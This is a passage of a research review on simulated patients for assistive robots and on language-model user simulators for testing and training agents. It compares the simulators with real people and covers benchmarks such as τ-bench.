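Two later projects gave simulated patients more realistic bodies. *RCareWorld* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used clinical measurements of six care recipients with disabilities from a stroke, spinal cord injuries, cerebral palsy or paralysis of one side of the body. The simulator distinguishes how far patients can move a joint themselves from how far a caregiver can move it. It can also model muscles, or soft tissue that gives way when the robot presses on it. In one speed test, adding soft tissue slowed the simulation from 507 to 87 frames per second.

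Ye and colleagues trained a robot to wipe the upper arm of one of these simulated patients, a woman with a spinal cord injury. The robot succeeded in 99% of simulated trials and in four of five trials with a real person. They chose a person with body dimensions similar to the simulated patient's and adjusted the robot's force to what that person found comfortable. Choosing someone of similar size avoided the kind of mismatch that had caused trouble in virtual reality, so the trials cannot show how the robot would do with someone taller or shorter.

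In *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), AI models generate a patient's body shape and pose, the furniture, and the robot's position and movements from a written request such as "scratch a person's right forearm." Other AI models check each part and flag needed corrections. The researchers then varied the simulated people and trained camera-based policies. Without further training, a real robot completed about 80% of its bathing and scratching tasks with 12 participants, compared with about 90% in simulation. This gap of 10 percentage points is much smaller than the Jaco's 30 in 2020, although the robots, tasks and scoring all differ. The simulated patients vary in shape, but each scenario still starts from a pose that suits the task.

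### Searching for movements that break a robot

A robot that works with a cooperative patient may still fail when the patient moves in a way that was absent from its training. Testers could find such movements by training a simulated patient to make the robot fail, but that patient might succeed by flailing in ways that no one does. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) introduces RIGID, a method that searches for movements that are both harmful and natural.

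They used the scratching task from Assistive Gym, with an itch at one of two points on the arm that only the patient knows. The method has five steps:

1. Train a patient and a robot together, then keep that patient fixed and train a new robot policy to help it. This policy succeeded almost every time.
2. Record 40 trials of the pair, about ten minutes in total. These recordings define natural movement.
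3. Train a second patient to make the robot's reward as low as possible. At the same time, train a network called a discriminator to tell this patient's movements from the recorded ones, and penalize the patient for movements that the discriminator can easily tell apart.
4. Repeat this with different penalties, training 54 adversarial patients for each robot policy.
5. Plot each patient by how natural its movements are and how badly the robot does with it. The line through the outermost points is the frontier.

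In symbols, the adversarial patient maximizes

−R − λD

where R is the robot's reward, D measures how far the patient's movements are from the recorded ones, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose one movement lowers R by 8 points and has a D of 10, while another lowers R by 5 and has a D of 2. With λ = 0.1, the first movement gains 8 − 1 = 7 points and the second 5 − 0.2 = 4.8, so the patient learns the more harmful but stranger movement. With λ = 1, the first loses 2 points and the second gains 3, so the patient learns the second. With λ = 0, only harm counts, and with a very large λ the patient simply imitates the recordings.

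If a robot fails only with very unnatural patients, its frontier drops steeply as naturalness rises. A smaller area under the frontier therefore means a less fragile robot. He and colleagues found many failures even with patients whose movements the discriminator mistook for recorded ones 40% to 80% of the time. In some failures, the robot hit the patient's head.

They then tested whether people could find worse failures. Eight newcomers let two of the robot policies scratch them in virtual reality, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make the robot fail. All their movements fell below the frontier, meaning that RIGID had found movements that were as natural but worse for the robot. The researcher also found it easier to break the policy with the larger area, under which the robot would start rotating unstably when the researcher extended an arm. These results are encouraging,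 but they cover only two policies, and one person who had helped develop the method did all the deliberate testing.

RIGID can also supply training material. The table compares four ways of training the robot.

| Training method | Area under the frontier | Success with the usual patient |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated patient | 0.630 | 100% |
| Three simulated patients | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which infers how each patient behaves | 0.668 | 95% |
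| One simulated patient plus failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

Existing methods made the robot more robust, according to He and colleagues, but by their own figures PALM, one of these methods, made it slightly more fragile. Training on failures found by a search worked best, though the comparison favors that approach because the same kind of search produced both the training cases and the test cases.

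### What counts as natural

In their experiments, He and colleagues define natural movement using recordings of a simulated patient trained on the robot's reward. The recordings include no real people. A movement counts as natural if it resembles what this patient does when the robot succeeds, so a real patient's tremor or startled flinch could count as unnatural.

The reference also depends on chance. When He and colleagues trained several robot-patient pairs with different random seeds, the patients moved differently. The same gesture could therefore be natural for one robot and unnatural for another just because they had trained with different simulated patients.

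The discriminator's scores largely matched the judgments of fifteen newcomers, but the researchers had first shown them the simulated patient and then asked which movements were closer to it. Their answers support the discriminator as a measure of resemblance to the simulated patient, but don't show that people would make those movements. The eight newcomers in virtual reality had also watched successful trials and been asked to make similar movements in their own way, so it isn't surprising that their movements looked natural by this standard.

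The discriminator has no memory either, so ordinary poses in an implausible order can still pass. He and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest using recordings of real people instead. Since ten minutes of recorded movement was enough in simulation, collecting comparable data from people seems feasible for this task, though real patients would probably vary more. Until such data are available, the failures that RIGID finds show that a policy can fail with patients who move much like the simulated one it trained with, but not how often real patients would trigger those failures.

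### Patients with preferences

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) simulates patients who differ in what they want as well as in how they move. Each patient has a preferred range of force and speed, a dislike of repeated poking, and a weight for each preference. These preferences account for a large part of the reward. The researchers trained 630 active patients with different preferences and disabilities for each of five tasks, then used them as partners for new robots.

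In the hardest test, a robot was trained with the five patients who cared most about speed and then tested with 625 others. It did significantly worse with these than with the patients it had trained with, almost entirely because it failed to meet their preferences. The gap shrank considerably when training included more patients or when the researchers chose the training and test patients at random.

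Assistax gains speed by leaving out physical detail. Its bodies are rigid, and it ignores collisions between parts unlikely to touch. In the bathing task, this let it run 412 times as fast as Assistive Gym. Hinckeldey and colleagues tested only simulated patients and acknowledge that learned policies do not capture the full complexity of human behavior. The experiment shows that robots can fail to generalize across preferences, but the researchers chose the ranges those preferences came from.

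### Helping someone stand up

A simulated patient who holds still is a poor model for tasks in which the person has to move. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot for two such tasks. In the first, the robot puts its arms under a seated person's armpits and helps them stand. In the second, the person puts their feet on the robot's footrests and holds a handle while the robot lifts and carries them.

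Their patient learns from three kinds of reward. Two of these are for taking part in the task, such as by raising the head and keeping the feet on the floor, and for moving realistically. A discriminator judges realism as in RIGID, but here the reference is a set of recordings of six real people. In the recordings of standing up, a second person played the robot by holding two sticks as its arms. In those of the transfer task, participants interacted with the real robot while it followed a fixed script.

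The last kind of reward is for variety. At the start of each episode, the patient receives a random code of four numbers, and another network predicts the code from what happens. The patient's reward is higher when the prediction is accurate, which encourages the patient to move differently for each code.

The table shows how these rewards affected the patient's movements when standing up. A higher realism score means the discriminator rated the movements as more like the recordings. Variety is the typical difference in joint angles between episodes.

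| Rewards beyond the task | Realism score | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Realism and variety | 0.384 | 5.2° |
| Realism only | 0.356 | 1.7° |
| Variety only | 0.002 | 8.1° |
| Neither | 0.003 | 2.8° |

The variety reward alone produced the widest range of movements, but they looked almost nothing like the recordings. With both rewards, the patient moved realistically and showed about three times as many degrees of variation as with the realism reward alone. The discriminator measures only how closely movements resemble those of the six people recorded, who may move differently from someone who needs help to stand.

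To train the robot, Ban and colleagues first wrote a controller that could read the simulated patient's exact position. They ran it with patients of different sizes and strengths and kept only the successful attempts, 957 for standing and 589 for transfers. They then trained a policy to imitate these attempts from the robot's joint positions and a three-dimensional image of the patient, both of which are also available on a real robot.

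In simulation, this policy succeeded in 95.7% of attempts to help someone stand and 74.0% of transfers. In failed transfers, the robot sometimes put its arms in the wrong place, so the patient could not reach the handle. Ban and colleagues suggest this happened because the patient's body was partly hidden from view and the training attempts contained few examples of recovering from an early mistake. Keeping only successful attempts makes such examples rarer.

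They also varied the patient's strength. Robots trained only with patients at full simulated strength succeeded in 90.3% of standing tests, compared with 94.0% for those trained only with patients at a quarter of that strength and 95.7% for those trained with both. The tests included intermediate strengths that no robot had trained with. The differences are no larger than the variation between groups of tests, so they only weakly support training with both, but they suggest that practice with weaker patients is at least as useful as with strong ones.

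Unlike a motionless patient, an active one may do the robot's work. Ban and colleagues checked for this by repeating 60 successful attempts but stopping the robot partway through the lift, after it had raised the patient by an average of 15 centimeters. None of the 60 patients finished standing up, so they did need the robot's help. This doesn't establish how strong they are, however, because they had learned to stand only with a robot's help and might not know how to use their strength without it.

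### From the simulator to a real lift

Ban and colleagues first tried the standing policy on a manikin. The real robot's arms moved up toward the armpits but did not reliably reach the height needed to support a person. The researchers then continued training with five demonstrations on the real robot, totaling less than six and a half minutes. After that, the robot helped one able-bodied participant stand, at reduced speed and with an operator ready to stop it.

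The participant had not appeared in the recordings or the demonstrations, so the test showed how the robot worked with an unfamiliar person. But an able-bodied person can usually stand up alone, so the test cannot show how much the robot helped. The paper reports no success rate for the real robot, and no real person tried the transfer policy. The system does not directly control how hard it pushes or lifts, which may matter more for a frail person than for this participant.

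Ban and colleagues designed the simulated patient to respond to appropriate assistance, but not to recover when the robot behaves strangely. They discarded encounters where this happened when collecting training data and counted them as failures in testing, so the robot had little chance to learn what a person does after a bad lift begins.

### How far people with disabilities took part

People with disabilities contributed most directly to RCareWorld, through clinical measurements and advice on its design. The final tests involved them much less. The 2020 virtual reality study excluded them, and Ban and colleagues tested their robot on one able-bodied person. He and colleagues describe their participants only as newcomers. Ye and colleagues chose their participant for body size and mention no disability.

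*Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly half of user studies of such robots include no one with the disabilities the robots are meant for. The share rises to more than half among studies that evaluate a technology after its development. Recruiting people with these disabilities is difficult, and a laboratory visit can require them to arrange a caregiver, a suitable vehicle and a new schedule for meals and medicine.

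Testing a robot only with able-bodied participants can make it look more capable than it is, because they can lean toward a misplaced spoon or shift their weight when a lift goes wrong. If such adjustments explain why the PR2 fed people more successfully than it fed simulated patients, that advantage might disappear for someone who cannot move their head.

Nanavati and colleagues describe several ways to include more people. In one project, two people with motor impairments worked as co-researchers throughout, and six others ate a meal with a feeding robot in a cafeteria, office or conference room. Another team took its robot arm to a trade fair for rehabilitation and care, where 24 people with motor impairments or related disabilities tried it over four days. Taking the robot to participants spares them much of the travel, but the researchers have to cope with noise, unreliable wireless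 connections and different equipment for each person.

Long collaborations also revealed things that a short trial would miss, such as that a person's vocal strength can vary from day to day, which affects how well speech controls work. In interviews and home visits for the project that later went to the trade fair, participants were wary of failures by fully autonomous robots and wanted to be in control at all times. The simulated patient in Assistive Gym can have tremors or weakness and can turn an arm to help, but it cannot tell the robot to stop.

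## How language-model users differ from real ones

A simulated chat user can object, complain or walk away because a language model writes its messages. Most developers instruct a general assistant model to act as the user. These simulators converse fluently, but researchers found that real people given the same tasks were curter and harder to please.

### A customer made of instructions

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents in which a simulator plays the customer. The agent works for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It talks to the customer and changes records in a database, for example to return an item or rebook a flight.

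The simulated customer is a language model, originally GPT-4, that receives a written instruction and the conversation so far. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction ends by describing her as in debt and sad today, but very brief. The model never sees what the agent does in the database, and it ends the conversation by writing a stop marker.

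The model playing the user gets general rules along with its individual instruction. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) tells the model to write one line at a time and not to give away the whole instruction at once. It also adds a second marker, for customers who leave dissatisfied. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tells the model to give information only when the agent asks for it, and never to invent any.

Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that only one final state of the database would be correct. A program can then score the agent by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the agent's messages contain the required figures. This makes scoring easy and consistent, but it requires customers to know exactly what they want and not change their minds.

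Developers often check whether a simulator follows its instructions, which is not the same as behaving like a person. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of the retail conversations they examined, and critical errors in 12%. In a new set of telephone-support tasks, they gave the customer a mock phone with limited controls, and the rates fell to 16% and 6%. A simulated customer who gives the wrong order number counts as faulty when judged on following instructions, although real customers also make this mistake. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a language model, describes changes to the customer's prompt that stop the customer from ending conversations too early. One of its prompts also tells the customer to restate the original request instead of choosing from the options the agent offers, as real customers often do.

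A simulator writes the user's side of the conversation and may also score the agent afterward. In τ-bench, a program scores the agent, but many other tests use a language model.

### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States and 31 language models play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. The people and the models dealt with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The people read an instruction, talked to the agent in a chat window, and then filled in a survey about it. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, for 495 conversations in total, so the researchers could also measure how much groups of people differ from each other.

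They compared behavior in four areas: communication style, how much information customers give and how early, how they clarify things, and how they react to errors. Each area combines several measures, which a program takes by counting words and matching patterns. For each measure, the Dice score compares the simulator's value M with the people's value H:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used polite words such as "please" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its turns, and people used them in 15.3% of theirs. The score is therefore 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6. A simulator that used them in only 4.8% of turns would get about the same score, because the formula treats too much politeness the same as too little. The score also depends only on the ratio between the two rates, so a rare habit counts as much as a common one.

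The second component, the calibration error, compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and found the absolute gap between the two success rates in each group, so that simulated success that is too high on easy tasks cannot cancel out success that is too low on hard ones. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each group by its number of tasks. If half the tasks are in one group, where the agent succeeds with 80% of simulated customers and 60% of real ones, and the rates are equal in every other group, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

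The last component compares the simulator's judgments of the agent with people's. It is the average difference between their survey ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The User-Sim Index is the average of six numbers: the scores for the four areas of behavior, 100 × (1 − calibration error), and 100 × (1 − rating difference). The table shows the results for people compared with each other and for six of the 31 simulators.

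| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Judging | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
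| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all the simulators, almost 17 points below the figure for people. Most simulators were weakest on style. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four models that developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human, including UserLM-8B, scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

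A simulator's score on one component can reveal little about its score on another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error as low as the one between groups of people, but it behaved less like a person than most other simulators did. It might therefore suit a developer who wants to predict an agent's success rate, but not one who wants realistic conversations.

The index can also miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tested the index's behavioral part on simulated users who had been told to approve broken work. It scored ordinary simulated users above the ones told to approve broken work about 55% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

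### Easier customers

People often answered in fragments. In the conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected, 29.0% of people's turns were three words or shorter, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. When the agent asked one customer for a name and ZIP code to process a return, the person typed only those. GPT-4o, given the same task, replied in full sentences and volunteered that it did not remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight.

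The simulators also reacted more calmly than people to the agent's errors. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, one person twice replied that it was the wrong reservation, without explaining further. Playing the user in the same task, GPT-4o apologized, asked for help finding the right trip, and told the agent to go ahead with another booking in the meantime. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. It also sounded unsure twice as often as people did, even when its instruction was clear.

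The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, and in up to 77.8% with simulators. A company relying on the most favorable simulator would expect the agent to fail about 22 customers in 100, when it would actually fail 36. Most general-purpose models made the agent look better than it was, but all four fine-tuned simulators made it look worse. Zhou and colleagues think these four had trouble following the instructions, so the agent's lower success rates with them are not a sign of realism. *MIMESIS* (2026) also found that leading assistant models make tasks easier than real people do, while models without assistant training make them harder.

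Zhou and colleagues attribute the high success rates to simulated customers who volunteer information and keep cooperating when the agent makes mistakes. This is plausible, but they did not vary each habit separately to see which mattered. Real people may also have made the agent fail by misreading their own instructions.

### Whose behavior the simulator matches

An average over all people can hide large differences between groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play retail customers from τ-bench with an agent that ran on GPT-4o. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American English, in three age groups. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four of 18 tasks. The researchers removed names and personality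 descriptions from the instructions to avoid influencing how people wrote.

In a first test on all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of simulator can therefore shift an agent's published score by almost 9 percentage points.

GPT-4o played the simulated customer in the comparison with people. The table shows the calibration error in percentage points for participants aged 18 to 34, from the best match to the worst, and how often the agent succeeded with them.

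| Participants | Calibration error | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Simulated customers were the poorest match for speakers of African American English and Indian English. In the United States, the gap in the agent's success rate between speakers of Standard American English and African American English widened with age. Among participants over 54, the agent succeeded with 52.1% of Standard American English speakers and 33.4% of African American English speakers. The overall gap remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). Because all the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American English speakers were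 Black, the study cannot show whether the agent struggled with the dialect itself or with something else that differed between the groups.

The differences in success between countries were not significant, and the ranking by calibration error is also uncertain. With 40 people doing four tasks each, chance alone would produce an error of about 5 points even if the simulator were perfectly calibrated.

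Part of the error comes from how Seshadri and colleagues measured difficulty. They ran each task five times with simulated customers and chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to five. A task that the agent can solve 20% of the time fails all five runs about a third of the time, so some tasks labeled impossible were merely hard. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on the tasks labeled impossible, and it would probably have succeeded sometimes with new simulated customers too. This effect is a weaker explanation for the result on tasks with three successes out of five, where the agent succeeded with only 39.0% of Americans. It also cannot explain the difference between the dialect groups, because they did the same tasks.

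The researchers then read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who had caused each failure. The agent was responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. The customer was responsible for 40.0% and 62.2% respectively, for example because of a misunderstanding or because they did only part of what the instruction asked. A developer who studies only simulated failures would therefore work mainly on the agent's mistakes and see few examples of how people get confused.

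### Users who thank and promise

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, studied conversations about planning a trip, a meal, a gift or how to learn a skill, tasks with no single correct outcome. They collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and generated another 1,856 with GPT models as the users. Each simulated user had a profile that included attributes such as age, occupation and spending habits. After each assistant reply, the researchers asked the simulated user whether to end the conversation. GPT-4o classified most of the behavior and agreed with human checkers on at least 89% of a sample.

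| Conversations in which the user ... | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| was polite | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| gave only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| gave no feedback | 71.7% | 0.3% |
| promised to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |

These differences are far larger than those in the customer-service studies, partly because they are measured per conversation rather than per turn, and one "thank you" may be enough for a whole conversation to count. Simulated users also wrote almost five times as much per turn as people did, 178 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 37. But both usually asked for a broad plan first and then went into detail, though simulated users often skipped the details when choosing presents.

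Real people faced 79 task descriptions and assistants from several companies, while the simulated users had only 22 descriptions and GPT assistants. But the difference in assistants does not explain the main contrasts. People who had a GPT assistant gave no feedback in 76.5% of conversations, slightly more often than those with other assistants.

Politeness is the most consistent difference between simulated and real users. Seshadri and colleagues found polite words in 39.2% of simulated customers' turns and 19.9% of people's. Message length differs less consistently. Their simulated customers wrote 13.4 words per turn, within the range of 11.2 to 14.8 for the groups of people, probably because the τ-bench prompt includes an instruction to write one line at a time. A simulator that matches people's average length may still lack the very short replies that Zhou and colleagues found in more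 than a quarter of people's turns.

### The simulator as a judge

Simulated users also rate agents more generously than people do. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer the survey about the agent, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three levels. Its answers also showed much more willingness to use the agent again, but were slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

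Wang and colleagues had both the simulated users and outside annotators rate the simulated users' conversations. The simulated users gave the advice 1.997 out of 2 for practical usefulness, and the annotators gave it 1.820. The gap was largest for the variety of the recipe suggestions, which the simulated users rated 1.59 and the annotators 0.65. An assistant that offers a single dish could therefore get a high rating from a simulated user even where a human reader would see little choice.

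In a case from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a simulated user asked for a complete package for a video channel, including a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both images and the other only text prompts for creating them with a different program, but the simulated user called both results "perfect."

Replacing the model's opinion with a fixed rule does not solve the problem. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench scored as failures were successful, and that a third of those it scored as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Neither judgment is always right, because a customer cannot see the database and may leave happy even though the agent returned the wrong item, and τ-bench's database check does not measure how tiresome the agent was to deal with.

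### Asking for more realistic users

Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated users more realistic by describing how real people behave in a persona prompt. On 50 tasks, they instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
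| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns with a change of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and gave less information at the start, as intended. But it also became too uncertain, and it used fewer emotional words than before, even though it was prompted to show frustration. Overall, the index fell by 6.3 points.

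Part of this fall comes from how the Dice score treats rare behavior. In the table, the large improvement in politeness raised the politeness score from 40 to 56, while a drop in emotional words of about one turn in 170 lowered the emotional-words score from 100 to 70. The increase in calibration error is harder to dismiss, because it means the agent's success rates with simulated users moved further from its success rates with people. Zhou and colleagues note that one small experiment does not show that prompting can never work.

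Seshadri and colleagues changed only one instruction, telling the simulated customer to use polite words at most once or twice per conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. The researchers also report that 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level, but with only five runs per task, many would have done so even with the same prompt. Giving the simulated customer a name and home city typical of India, Kenya or Nigeria reduced the error for India by 7.9 points, increased it for Kenya by 8.6, and made almost no difference for Nigeria.

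In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) used separate programs to add difficult behavior to simulated customers. The customers can ask for services that don't exist, chat about unrelated topics, lose patience, or send unfinished messages. After each failure or delay, an impatient customer becomes more likely to get angry, and it stays cynical after the first outburst. Agents did much worse with these customers than with cooperative ones.

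Shim and colleagues also made sure that every simulated customer eventually provided all the information the agent needed, repeating any conversation where this did not happen, so that a failure shows a weakness in the agent. But these customers may be rude, yet they never forget part of their request. Seshadri and colleagues, in contrast, traced most failures in conversations with real people to the customer. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) relies less on guesses about difficult customers and searches for personas that produce conversations similar to recorded human ones.

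### People playing customers

The participants in all three comparisons with people were playing a role too. Nobody in the τ-bench studies had bought an air purifier or stood to lose money if the agent returned the wrong item. Real customers might check the agent's work more carefully, or give up sooner. Real customers also often don't have the details in front of them, as people who have just read an instruction do.

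Zhou and colleagues may have made their participants look more cooperative than they were. They kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the person had played the role and answered the survey conscientiously. In a sample of 51 that one of the researchers also checked, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that the researcher considered acceptable. If it rejected curt or careless people more often, the true gap between people and simulators is larger than the reported one. Carroll and colleagues faced a similar problem in Overcooked, where excluding uncooperative players affected the result.

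τ-bench's scoring is also flawed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In many of these, the agent should refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged. People and simulators faced the same tasks and scoring, so this doesn't obviously favor either, but it makes the exact success rates less meaningful. It may also hide differences between customers, since an agent can pass such a task whatever the customer writes.

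*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* uses 351 sessions in which people worked with an agent on their own projects, such as apps, games and designs, rather than role-playing. Simulated users then took over the same projects. One real user, who wanted a program that displays a crosshair over a video game, complained that the colors weren't updating. The simulated user in the same project told the agent which line of code to correct. This simulator, which ran on a model called Terra, included code in its messages about three and a half times as often as the real users did. An agent that works with it gets diagnostic help that most of the agent's real users could not give.

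## What assistants learn from simulated users

An assistant that practices with polite, forthcoming users may learn habits that don't suit other users. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of one assistant with different simulated users and having 283 people compare the results. People did not prefer the copy trained with a role-playing simulator to the original assistant. They preferred the copy trained with a fine-tuned simulator, a language model trained on real users' messages.

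### One round of training

Suh and colleagues trained the assistant with multi-turn reinforcement learning. The simulator and two judge models are given the user's intent, but the assistant is not. The judges score each conversation as a whole, and the average of their scores is the assistant's reward. The assistant has five separate conversations with the simulator from the same starting point, which differ because both models choose their words partly at random. Training then makes the assistant's replies in the higher-scoring conversations more likely and those in the lower-scoring ones less likely.

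This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A conversation's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so the advantages run from −1.4 to 1.4. Everything the assistant wrote in a conversation gets the same advantage. A good question in a conversation that scored below average therefore becomes less likely, unless it leads to better results in other conversations.

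A simulator does harm if it changes which replies score best, for example by answering a vague question that would make a real user give up. Raising every score by two points does no harm, because only score differences within a group count.

Each training round collects 320 conversations and uses them for four updates of 80 each. A full run has about 300 rounds and takes around three days on eight graphics cards, most of which run the simulator and the judges.

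### Four simulated users

Suh and colleagues built four simulators from one language model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used the same judges, scoring instructions, training method and initial assistant with all four simulators. The assistant had 3 billion parameters.

- The simple role-player writes all the user's messages. Its prompt tells it to put in little effort, make occasional mistakes and mention personal preferences.
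- The second role-player has the same prompt, but each conversation opens with a real user's first message.
- The third also starts with a real message, and its prompt may add a persona, such as someone who is impatient, types carelessly or asks for things the assistant cannot do.
- The fine-tuned simulator learned from the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It too starts with a real message. It usually recognizes when a real user would stop, whereas the role-players almost never end a conversation.

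The first test used WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. The assistant wrote only the final reply, and three models not used in training checked it against a list of about 11 requirements.

| Simulator in training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Simple role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
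| Role-player with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real opening messages account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the simple role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. Personas added another 1.1 points, but assistants trained with and without them performed about equally when compared directly. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the simple role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points. The difference was not significant in math and coding, where a task often has one correct answer.

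Switching the persona-based role-player to a newer model with 32 billion parameters did not significantly improve the trained assistant, which met 59.2% of the requirements. With fine-tuned simulators, the assistant's score rose with the simulator's size, from 60.7% at 7 billion parameters to 61.5% at 14 billion and 64.8% at 32 billion. A larger model can learn more from real messages, but a role-player is not trained on them, and greater fluency does not make it more typical of users.

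### What people preferred

Each participant in the human study chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and worked on it for at least five turns. Two unnamed assistants answered every message side by side. The participant picked the better reply, explained the choice and continued from there. A tie counted as half a win for each assistant.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
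|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simple role-player vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs. trained with the simple role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as natural and attentive to context, though some found its replies too long. They liked the complete drafts from the assistant trained with the role-player, but many found them stiff and full of bullet points.

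Realistic follow-up messages may not explain the whole difference, because the simple role-player also invents its opening messages. No participant tried the assistants trained with the other two role-players, so the study cannot show whether people would still prefer the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator when both simulators start from real messages. On WildBench, that assistant kept most of its lead under this condition.

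The study also covers only writing tasks in English and one small assistant. A smaller assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced the same ranking of simulators on WildBench, but no human users tried it. A much larger assistant might gain less because it already copes with awkward users, or it might be better at exploiting a simulator's quirks.

### Changing partners

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on other WildChat conversations, mostly with newer assistants. The table shows scores out of 100 from the judges used in training. Each column is an assistant, named after the simulator it trained with.

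| Simulator in testing | Untrained | Simple role-player | Real openings | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

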